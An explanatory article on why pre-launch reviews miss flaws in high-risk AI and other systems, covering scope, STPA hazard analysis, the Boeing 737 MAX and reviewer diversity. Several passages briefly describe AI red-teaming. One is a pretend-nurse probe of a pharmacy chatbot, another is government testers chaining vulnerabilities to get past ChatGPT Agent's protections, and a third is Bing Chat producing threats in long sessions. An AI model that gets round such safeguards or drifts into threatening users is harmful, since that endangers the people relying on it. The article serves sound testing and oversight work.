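# Why reviews before launch miss vulnerabilities, and the consequences for high-risk AI systems

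## What a pre-launch review does, and where a flaw can escape it

A pre-launch review includes all the checks people make for flaws in a system before it goes into use. The system might be a payroll website, a hospital infusion pump, or an AI model that decides which emergency caller gets the next ambulance. Reviewers read its code and settings, attack it as an intruder would, try to trick it into behaving badly, and run it on cases whose right answers they already know. Then somebody decides whether to launch. Serious flaws survive these checks even when the reviewers are competent and honest, partly because each kind of check can find only certain flaws.

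### The kinds of review

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between examining a system and testing it. Examining means studying the system's documents, code, settings and logs, while testing means running it and comparing what it does with what it should do.

In a security review, someone looks for weaknesses in a system's code, design or configuration, mostly by examining them without running the system. For example, a reviewer reading a web shop's code might see that it puts whatever a customer types in the search box straight into a database query. A customer could then type database commands to read or delete other people's orders. Scarfone and colleagues rate reading the source code of custom software as usually cheaper and more efficient than probing the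 finished program from outside. But reading the code does not reveal defects in the interfaces between components, or problems that arise when compiling, linking or installing the program.

Penetration testers imitate real attacks on the running system, often with the tools real attackers use. They mostly look for weaknesses that can be combined. A tester might find a forgotten server that still has its factory password, find an administrator's login in a file there, and use the login to open the salary database. The test proves that a way in exists and shows how far it leads. But a test team has only a week or two and avoids anything that might crash the network, while an attacker can take months and has no reason to avoid a crash. For that reason, Scarfone and colleagues expect testing to find fewer weaknesses in policy and configuration than examination does.

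Red teaming is broader. People or programs try to make the system fail, as an adversary or a difficult user would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. To red-team a pharmacy chatbot, a tester might say that she is a nurse on a night shift, that the patient is getting worse and that she needs the maximum dose now, then watch whether the chatbot drops its usual checks. A red team can find failures that nobody had thought to write a test for, but red teaming is a poor way to count them. Scarfone and colleagues make this point about covert tests, a similar method in which the target's own IT staff do not know that a test is under way. Covert testers aim to show how much damage an intruder could do, and they normally get in through the most rudimentary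 weakness they find. Once they are in, they have little reason to look for other weaknesses.

An evaluation is a repeatable test that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, a developer could have a system rank 2,000 recorded emergency calls by priority and count how often it disagrees with the priorities doctors agreed on. The developer can use this count to compare this month's version with last month's. But if no caller in the recordings whispers because an intruder is in the house, the test doesn't measure how the system handles whispered calls.

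These methods overlap, and a careful organisation uses several, since no single technique gives a full picture of a system's security.

### Vulnerabilities, latent flaws, misses and barriers

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker, or an unlucky combination of events, can turn into harm. Unlucky events matter as much as attackers, and even a computer security guide by Scarfone and colleagues defines the word to include weaknesses that something could "trigger" as well as ones that somebody could exploit.

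Many vulnerabilities are latent flaws, which are already in the system but do no harm until some condition sets them off. A program that schedules hospital medication and miscounts the days in leap years will work correctly through three years of testing and use, then go wrong on 29 February.

A miss is a flaw that was present and within the scope of the review, but that the reviewers did not find. The scope is the parts, uses and kinds of harm that the reviewers have to cover. If nobody asked them to look at the medication scheduler, its leap-year flaw does not count as a miss, even though it could still harm patients.

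Some systems also have a barrier, which is anything that stops a flaw from causing harm, such as a hardware interlock that cuts the power, a nurse who checks the dose, or an automatic shutdown. A flaw that the review missed may never hurt anyone if a sound barrier is in place, but without a barrier, the review was the last chance to catch it.

### What "high-risk" means

In everyday use, a high-risk AI system is one whose failure could kill or injure people or seriously damage their rights or livelihood. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines the term slightly differently.

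An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways under the rule reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and that product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment before sale. The second is through the EU AI Act's *Annex III*, a list of uses that includes ranking emergency calls, filtering job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness, marking students' work, and serving as a safety component in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The list also includes systems that decide who receives public benefits because, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, they may have a significant impact on a person's livelihood and fundamental rights.

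A system with a use on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to systems that profile individual people. The provider decides whether the exception applies and must document that judgement before launch, so a system's legal status can depend on an assessment by the company that wants to sell it. The list also deliberately omits some uses. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, although a false alarm from one of those could plausibly freeze someone's account when their rent is due.

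The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised the rule in July 2026. Under the revised rule, AI used only for convenience or to optimise performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also postponed the legal duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

### Five places where a flaw escapes

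A review removes a flaw only if several things go right, and the flaw can escape at any of five points.

A review may miss a flaw because it is out of scope. Test plans in computer security commonly contain an "exclude list" of systems that the testers may not touch, so they won't find flaws there. AI reviews are often limited to the model, and Majumdar and colleagues criticize most AI red teams for neglecting the product and the people around it. Conventional security teams can have the opposite problem and leave out the AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about red teams in conventional cybersecurity and 99 about AI red teams. None of the 69 described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the 99 reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that are routine in conventional cybersecurity.

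Even when a flaw is in scope, a review can miss it because no test triggers it. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a scanner that looks for unauthorised wireless devices. It listens to one channel at a time, often for a few hundred milliseconds, so a working scanner can miss a rogue device that transmits on channel 5 while the scanner is on channel 1.

Testing can also trigger a flaw without anyone noticing. The error message may be in the log among thousands of harmless lines, or a tester may take a chatbot's strange answer for a quirk. The many false alarms from automated scanners make this worse, because someone with the right expertise has to pick out the real flaws among them.

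Some flaws are noticed but not acted on, sometimes because of a launch date and sometimes because their risk was misjudged. A scanner may label each of several weaknesses "low risk" even though an attacker who chains them together could take over the network. Scarfone and colleagues warn that such labels give the assessor false confidence.

Finally, the repair may fail, or a later change may undo it. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, fix it and then verify that the fix has not introduced a new problem. They consider red teaming without these steps a performance. For a similar reason, Scarfone and colleagues advise retesting an application after every significant patch or modification.

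The table below shows the combined effect of these points on 1,000 hypothetical flaws of similar difficulty. The probabilities are invented, and each one applies only to the flaws that got through the row above it.

| What has to happen | Invented probability | Flaws that escape here | Flaws still on the way to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw is in scope | 0.9 | 100 | 900 |
| A test triggers it, or a reader reaches it | 0.7 | 270 | 630 |
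| Someone notices it | 0.6 | 252 | 378 |
| Someone acts on it | 0.8 | about 76 | about 302 |
| The fix works and lasts | 0.9 | about 30 | about 272 |

The review removes only about a quarter of the flaws, since 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 is about 0.27. This is so even though each step succeeds at least 60% of the time, and a manager might be fairly content with any one of these figures alone. Of the 728 or so flaws that remain, 522 are misses in the strict sense, meaning they were in scope and nobody found them. The other 206 were either out of scope or found but not permanently fixed.

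Improving a single step has a limited effect. If the reviewers in this example noticed every flaw that a test triggered or that was in front of them, the share of flaws removed would rise from 27% to about 45%. If all five steps succeeded 90% of the time, it would be 59%. To remove 90% of flaws, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

In a real review, nobody can fill in the whole table. An organisation that keeps good records can count how many reported flaws it acted on and how many of the fixes held. It cannot directly count the flaws that no test triggered, because it doesn't know they exist. The late steps are therefore the easiest to measure, and a team can have an excellent record of closing reported issues even if most of its flaws are never reported. Individual flaws can also differ widely from the average. A factory password left in place probably passes every step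 with a probability close to 1. A flaw that needs three unlikely events at once may have almost no chance of being triggered by a test, so the flaws left at launch will tend to be unusual.

### Reading code and sampling a model

How hard each step is depends a good deal on whether the reviewer is examining ordinary software or a trained AI model. Programmers write source code so that other people can understand it, so a reviewer can find a flaw by reading the code line by line, without having to trigger the flaw. For example, a reviewer can find the leap-year mistake in August without simulating a leap day.

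A trained model has no such text. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and Sinha and colleagues write that people understand a model through its inputs and outputs. Researchers have made some progress in interpreting the internals, but many problems remain open. So the reviewer mostly has to give the model sample tasks and look at what comes out. A failure that none of those tasks triggers will usually stay invisible, however carefully the reviewer looks.

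Sampling also changes a tester's goal. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) contrasts software testers, who typically try to cover the space of possible inputs and outputs evenly, with testers of an AI system, who try to cover the tasks users will bring after launch, in roughly the same proportions. The second approach is sensible when the range of possible behaviour is too large to cover, but someone has to guess what users will do, and even very long observation may not reveal every kind of failure. Someone also has to decide whether each output is a failure. A wrong dose in a table is easy to mark as wrong, but deciding whether a long, polite, partly correct answer is a failure takes judgement, which also makes such failures harder to notice.

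The last step, fixing the flaw, also differs. A small code change can often repair a security flaw in ordinary software, but Sinha and colleagues write that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Their example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so that a classifier mislabels it. Patching a model against one such picture does not remove the weakness, and researchers have made little progress in making models robust to these images in over a decade of study.

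The division between ordinary software and AI models is not clean. Some ordinary software reaches the reviewer without its source code and has to be tested from outside, much as a model does. Some conventional flaws are also hard to fix, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. And an AI product usually contains a good deal of ordinary software. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes typical systems as several models inside a pipeline of data collection, infrastructure and downstream decisions, where a failure can begin in any part. Someone reviewing the emergency-call system would have to read the code that passes each call to the model, sample the model's rankings, and check how the code and the model interact. Sinha and colleagues also advise designers to put layers of other defences around the model rather than rely on it being flawless.

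## Setting the scope: flaws that nobody was asked to look for

Before anyone searches a system for flaws, someone has to write down what the search will cover. For the system that ranks emergency calls, this document might be two pages long. It would list the version under review, the parts reviewers may access, the harms to look for and the number of days available. It would also include a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what abilities. The review will miss flaws outside this scope because nobody was asked to look for them.

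Conventional security teams settle these matters with the system's owner in a pre-engagement stage. Sinha and colleagues advise teams to use this stage to estimate what each part of an AI system is worth to its owner and how likely an attacker is to exploit it, and to consult psychologists, virologists or other specialists when the possible harms require their expertise. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage. The teams may well have agreed a scope without reporting it, but then readers can't tell which flaws the teams had no chance of finding.

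### The model or the product, and whose list of harms

A review can cover the model alone or the whole product. Reviewing the model alone is cheaper and easier to repeat. The reviewers feed it transcripts of calls and check the priorities it assigns, and they can start before anyone has built the rest of the product. But suppose the speech-recognition software drops the word "not" from "he's not breathing". The model will then assign a sensible priority to the wrong sentence, and a review of the model alone will miss the error.

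The other choice is where to get the list of harms. The developer knows how the system works and can write a list in an afternoon, but a developer who assumed that every caller can speak will probably write a list that assumes it too. Dispatchers know about callers who whisper, hang up or ring back three times, though they may know little about the software. Past incidents show harms that really happened, but they can't include the failures of something new. Majumdar and colleagues suggest asking everyone with a stake in the system what it must never do, because the answers often reveal unstated assumptions.

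These lists are worth combining, but the result would still contain only what somebody happened to remember or imagine. A hazard analysis is a more systematic way to fill the gaps.

### Working backwards from losses

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. With older methods, engineers mostly divide a system into components and ask how each might fail. Leveson, a safety engineer, objects that accidents also happen when every component does what its designers intended. One of her examples is a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled all the rental cars on the crossing, and the ferries came to a standstill until tow trucks had dragged the cars away.

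The emergency-call system can illustrate the four steps of STPA. In this invented version, an AI tool reads the transcript of each call and the call-taker's notes, gives the call a priority and sorts the queue. A human dispatcher sends ambulances to the calls at the top.

The first step is to list the losses that people most want to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to them. A loss here might be a patient's death, an avoidable injury or a leak of private medical details. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. For example, a patient in mortal danger waits while an ambulance that could have reached them goes to someone else. A speech recognition failure doesn't belong on the list because it is only one possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming components this early makes other causes easy to overlook.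 They recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. Reversing each hazard gives a rule that the system must obey, such as that no patient in mortal danger may wait while an ambulance that could reach them goes to someone else.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives and receives commands, and what information comes back. The dispatcher commands the ambulance crews, who report their position by radio. The tool orders the queue, and the dispatcher can overrule it by moving a call. Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw. Here, the analysts might notice that no arrow runs from patients already in the queue back to the tool, so it is unclear how the tool would receive an update if a patient's condition worsened.

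The third step is to ask when each command would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a command can be dangerous, and they consider the list complete.

| How a command can be unsafe | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Its absence causes a hazard | The tool does not move a call up when the patient stops breathing |
| Its presence causes a hazard | The tool moves a call down while the patient is having a heart attack |
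| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The tool moves a call up after the last nearby ambulance has left |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The tool keeps a call at the top after a crew has arrived, so a second crew goes there too |

Each entry has to state the circumstances, because moving a call down is part of the tool's job and is unsafe only when the patient is in danger.

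The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. The one in the first row of the table could start when a man rings with mild chest pain and the tool reasonably puts him eighth in the queue. Eleven minutes later he collapses, and his daughter rings from her own phone. The telephone software matches the address and files her call as a duplicate, which keeps the queue tidy. The tool ranks only new entries, so the man stays eighth. The dispatcher sees the duplicate mark and assumes that the ranking already takes the second call into account.

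Nothing has broken in this scenario, and the model would give either transcript the right priority. A reviewer working through a list of known attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions in the input, poisoned training data or theft of the model, would miss the problem because it needs no attacker. Once someone has described the problem, the fix is fairly simple. The tool would rank the call again whenever anyone rings back about it, and show the dispatcher when it last did so.

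STPA can also cover attackers. For each scenario, the analysts ask whether an adversary could cause it. For example, someone who wanted to delay an ambulance could report a sprained ankle at the victim's address before the real emergency call came in.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at a lower cost. This claim needs some caution because they developed and teach the method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations instead of giving figures. The method also depends on the diagram. If the analysts had never heard of the duplicate filter, they might have drawn a control structure without it and missed the scenario. But STPA does require analysts to write down their assumptions, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions among the causes of accidents that the method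 can help people anticipate. Flawed assumptions contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight.

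*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in March 2016, during development, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let the MCAS software move the stabiliser more at low speed. One of them, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

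Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to counter an unwanted MCAS activation. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, act immediately to counter it and follow the procedure they had memorised. Boeing therefore rated an unwanted activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". FAA guidance supported these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

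Boeing tested the pilots' response, but under easier conditions than a real sensor fault would create. In the simulator, its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the false reading that might be the cause. A false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagree. The test pilots faced none of these alarms, but the crews who later met the fault had to work out which ones mattered while also dealing with the moving stabiliser.

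Even without the alarms, a Boeing test pilot in a November 2012 simulator session took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The House committee found the test result in at least six internal Boeing documents but found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA. Boeing was not legally required to share it.

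The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a Lion Air aircraft with a replacement sensor that read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS activated on its flight to Jakarta later that day. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing about this remedy. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

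On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, one of its sensors began to read about 59 degrees too high. This crew did cut the power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was already so nose-heavy that they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Flight data suggest that they later restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

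This was partly a failure of scope. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators and technical experts, reviewed the certification. In a passage that Reuters quoted, its report *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" in the documents that Boeing sent to the FAA. Boeing also had a reason to play down MCAS. In 2013, its employees planned to describe the software as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

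But several people noticed the weakness. In 2015, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, another engineer asked whether its repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot might fight it and end up badly out of trim. Strictly speaking, these flaws were not misses, because people had seen them. They looked acceptable because people assumed that pilots would cope.

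Testing did miss a flaw in a related part of the aircraft. On more than 80% of the fleet, an alert that should have shown when the two sensors disagreed did not work. Boeing tested the software in July 2015 without detecting the flaw, and after discovering it in 2017 planned to leave the repair until 2020.

Accounts differ on whether Boeing reassessed MCAS after the 2016 redesign. The House committee found that Boeing had not re-evaluated the system or analysed what single or multiple failures could do. According to a note in the NTSB report, pilots evaluated the system again in a simulator, and Boeing then left the hazard rating unchanged. Both accounts could be true, since a simulator flight can show how pilots handle an activation without revealing which faults might cause one.

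The NTSB's seven recommendations focused more on the assumptions about pilots than on MCAS itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the investigators wanted the FAA to develop robust ways to check assumptions about how pilots handle dangerous failures, and to require similar reassessments of most other passenger aircraft. They also wanted design changes to limit the danger when pilots don't behave as the manufacturer expects. These changes matter because even a careful test of human behaviour won't cover every way a pilot might react.

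With hindsight, the flaw clearly belongs in STPA's table as "MCAS pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is normal." The fourth step would then have led analysts to ask about false sensor readings. It is much less certain that a team working to Boeing's schedule would have pursued the answer.

### When the review stops at the model

Assumptions about users can fail in the same way with AI systems. In February 2023, Microsoft released a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine. Within days, users were publishing long conversations in which it produced threats and declarations of love. Microsoft wrote on its blog that sessions of 15 or more questions could draw the chatbot away from its intended tone, and it temporarily limited conversations to five turns. It later wrote that internal testing would not typically turn up such long sessions. A tester who tried thousands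 of separate questions would have had little chance of finding the problem, because it developed over the course of a conversation.

In their 2025 criticism of model-centred red teaming, Majumdar and colleagues propose that reviewers start well before a model exists. Their scope runs from the first idea through design and data to the system's retirement. At the idea stage, a red team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all. At the design stage it would ask, for example, how users might come to rely on the system too much. Majumdar and colleagues also point out that most testing is in English, and that many employees who do red teaming know little about linguistics, law or the history and culture of the people who will use the product.

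Sinha and colleagues make a similar argument from computer security. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it involves AI, and parts that are safe on their own can be vulnerable in combination. Designers can also build a secure system from insecure parts if they put the right controls around them. A review of the model alone may therefore pass a model that is dangerous in its product, or flag a weakness that the product already guards against.

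Some specialists disagree. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI differs so much from ordinary software that each needs red teams focused on its own problems, and that forcing AI into the habits of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing quickly. Majumdar and colleagues themselves concede that security practices may not transfer well to probabilistic systems. This is a good reason to have model specialists on the team, but a weaker reason to leave out the telephone software, since a patient whose call ends up in the wrong place is affected the same way whichever part failed. Both papers rely mainly on published literature. Neither includes a count of how many more flaws a wider review finds, and company practice may have changed since 2025.

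### Spreading the effort

A wider scope leaves less time to investigate each potential flaw. Suppose a team has 40 working days and its analysis of the emergency-call system has identified 25 unsafe commands. An equal split gives each command just over a day and a half, which may be too little to investigate any of them properly. A narrow review that finds three serious flaws could be more useful than a broad one that finds none.

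The usual remedy is to rank by consequence. STPA links every unsafe command to a hazard and every hazard to a loss, so once people have ranked the losses, they can rank the commands. If six of the 25 commands could lead to a death, the team might spend five days on each and share the remaining ten days among the other 19, at about half a day each. The team then covers the full set mostly through analysis, which takes less effort than testing, and looks most deeply at the commands where missing a flaw would do the most harm.

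Such a ranking went wrong on the 737 MAX, where assessors gave MCAS a moderate rating because they had assumed the pilots would stop the harm. Leveson and Thomas avoid this by assuming the worst case, so an unsafe command stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. But in an emergency service, almost any command can lead to a death if circumstances are bad enough, so the ranking no longer helps much. A sensible tiebreaker is to put first the commands whose safeguard is missing or has never been tested under the conditions in which people would need it. The lowest-ranked commands should stay in the scope document with a note that nobody examined them closely, so that whoever approves the launch can see the gap.

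### Signs of a scope that is too narrow

Some signs of a poor scope appear before the search begins. If every harm on the list matches a test the team already owns, the team probably based the list on its tests. It is also a bad sign if nobody who will use the system or depend on it contributed to the list. A scope is out of date if it was written before the last major change to the system, such as an increase in what the software may do without approval.

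Scope documents often contain a sentence such as "the operator will intervene", as if that settled the matter. Someone should be able to say how quickly the operator has to act, what else will need the operator's attention at that moment, and who has tested whether the operator can intervene under those conditions. The same questions apply to the human driver who was supposed to take over in Uber's fatal test-car crash of 2018.

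Other signs that the scope is too narrow appear during the review. If a team reports 60 findings about the model's answers and none about the speech recognition, the queue or the dispatcher's screen, probably nobody looked at those parts, though they may be excellent. When reviewers keep asking whether they may examine something, the scope often has a gap there. A growing number of observations marked "out of scope" often indicates a gap too. Somebody with the authority to change the scope ought to read those observations before the review ends.

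## Choosing the reviewers: why several people can miss the same flaw

Once a team has settled the scope of a review, it has to choose the reviewers. Teams usually ask several people because any one person can overlook a flaw, but this helps less than expected because people tend to overlook the same flaws.

One reviewer is rarely enough, even for a small program. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities were of three common types, including the search-box flaw described earlier, in which a customer's typing reaches the database as a command. None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers did not reliably do better, so choosing reviewers by years of experience might not have helped much. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended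 to report more false ones. Perhaps some were more willing to report a suspicion. If so, a reviewer who never raises a false alarm may also be leaving real flaws unreported.

Reviewers on large projects also miss security flaws. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied why some security defects get through code review in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system whose developers must review each other's code. Reviewers on such projects do consider security. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) examined 135,560 review comments from the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP, and found that reviewers had raised concerns about 35 of 40 kinds of coding weakness. But a reviewer who spots a weakness in one file can still miss the same weakness in another.

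### When mistakes coincide

Open-source developers have traditionally trusted large numbers of reviewers to find flaws. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) gives the programmer Eric Raymond's maxim as "Many eyes make all bugs shallow." Simple arithmetic seems to support it. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 33% chance of finding any given flaw. The chance that all five miss it is 0.67⁵, or about 14%, so together they should catch about 86% of the flaws.

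This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's failure to see a flaw doesn't make the next person more likely to miss it. The classic test of that assumption involved people writing programs rather than reviewing them. Since the late 1970s, some engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions at once and using the answer that most of them gave. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

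Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran every version on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

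Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The results ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level, according to the conclusion that Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes on his blog. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

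The experiment covered one programming problem, and most of the programmers were students with little work experience. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to that problem. Some supporters of the multi-version method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The question is topical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. Versions from the same model may well share its mistakes, and so may AI reviewers built on that model.

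### Why some flaws are hard for everyone

People can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a mathematical model of such coincident errors for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In their model, some inputs are harder than others for everyone, so separately written programs tend to fail on the same ones. For example, many programmers handle ordinary values correctly but make mistakes at a boundary, such as a call that arrives at exactly midnight.

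Suppose half of the flaws in a system are easy to find and half are hard. Each reviewer independently finds any given easy flaw with probability 0.6 and any given hard flaw with probability 0.06. Five reviewers would then catch about 99% of the easy flaws but only 27% of the hard ones, or about 63% overall. If every flaw had the average probability of 0.33, they would catch about 86%.

| Number of reviewers | Flaws found if all are equally hard | Flaws found if half are easy and half are hard |
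|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 55% | 48% |
| 5 | 86% | 63% |
| 10 | 98% | 73% |
| 20 | more than 99.9% | 85% |

Even 20 reviewers in the right-hand column do slightly worse than five in the middle column. The first three reviewers find about 94% of the easy flaws, so later reviewers spend much of their effort finding those flaws again.

The size of the loss follows from a short formula. Call the chance that a reviewer misses a particular flaw *q*. Two reviewers who work separately both miss it with probability *q*². Averaged over all the flaws, this is

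average of *q*² = (average of *q*)² + variance of *q*,

where the variance measures how much the flaws differ in difficulty. In the example, *q* is 0.4 for the easy flaws and 0.94 for the hard ones, which gives an average of 0.67 and a variance of about 0.07. Two reviewers therefore both miss about 52% of the flaws, compared with 45% if every flaw were equally hard. The variance can't be negative, so differences in difficulty always make a second reviewer of the same kind less useful.

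The qualification "of the same kind" matters because a flaw that is hard for one group to find may be easy for another. Suppose the five reviewers of the emergency-call system are all security engineers, who easily find flaws in the software but rarely notice flaws in how callers and dispatchers use it. Replacing two of them with experienced dispatchers who have the opposite strengths raises the share of flaws the team finds from 63% to about 91%, although each reviewer still finds a third of the flaws on average. This exceeds the 86% for independent reviewers because the two groups' blind spots hardly overlap. Real people won't differ so neatly, but the example suggests that a manager who can add one more reviewer should look for someone unlike the others, even if that person is no better on average.

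### Different methods and different habits

Reviewers can also differ in how they search. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compares four methods on OpenMRS, a medical records system used by clinics around the world, with almost four million lines of code. One automated method scanned the source code for suspicious patterns, and another automatically tested the program while it ran. In the third method, people worked through a planned set of tests based on a security standard. In the fourth, they explored the program freely and made up tests as they went along.

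Each method found vulnerabilities that the other three missed. Scanning the source code found the most, but free exploration found more severe ones, so a manager who compared only the totals might have dropped the wrong method. The two manual methods found about as many vulnerabilities per hour as the automated ones, or more. But using all four methods took a lot of work. Four graduate students spent a combined 11 months full-time and 20 months part-time on the comparison, and a large university class also contributed. The comparison covered only one system, and the best mix of methods for a small program could be quite different.

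Telling people to look in different places may not be enough. Fulton, Votipka and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the How and the Why*, followed 14 student teams in a three-week course. Each team wrote software to control a smart home, then attacked the other teams' programs while repairing its own. Teams that found the same vulnerability had to share the points, which rewarded finding flaws nobody else had. Even so, the teams strongly preferred simple flaws. They rarely looked for flaws that came from misunderstanding a security requirement, which took deeper knowledge and more focused tests to find.

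Teams often caught their own simple slips while testing, but they rarely discovered that they had misunderstood a requirement until another team exploited the resulting flaw. Someone who thinks that a guest's access should continue after the host has lost theirs will write a program that works that way and a test that confirms it. More testing by the same person won't help, but a colleague who read the requirement differently might see the problem at once. The teams were made up of students, and professionals may search more widely, but they can misread a requirement too.

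### Insiders, outsiders, experts and the public

In-house reviewers know the system, can read its code and internal records, and will be available later to check repairs. But they may also share the builders' assumptions. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) lists three common criticisms of in-house AI red teams: the testers may know too much about what they are testing, they tend to use the developer's categories of harm instead of the users', and they may be too similar to one another.

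Outside specialists bring different habits and sometimes a combination of skills that the developer lacks. In 2025, a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the team found two new security vulnerabilities and combined them with an attack on the AI itself to get past the product's protections. The team included experts in both conventional security and AI agents, and a specialist in only one of these fields might have found only part of the attack.

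Finding other flaws takes knowledge of the setting in which people will use the system. A paramedic might notice that the emergency-call tool ranks a patient as stable because he has stopped complaining of pain, when he is losing consciousness. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) acknowledges that one organisation would struggle to hire leading experts in every field that matters to AI safety, and recommends working with outside groups that employ them. Experts can also help grade the results, since an engineer may not recognise a dangerous answer. But a paramedic may not know how to make software fail, so it makes sense to pair one with an experienced tester.

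Members of the public can bring languages and life circumstances that a professional team lacks. Kennedy and colleagues describe three public red-teaming exercises from 2024. The first, part of a pilot programme at NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make factual errors and a film guide reveal endings. In the second, a team chosen from the 30 highest scorers attacked AI features in office software. The third, in partnership with a Singapore government agency, looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages, a range few companies could cover with their own staff.

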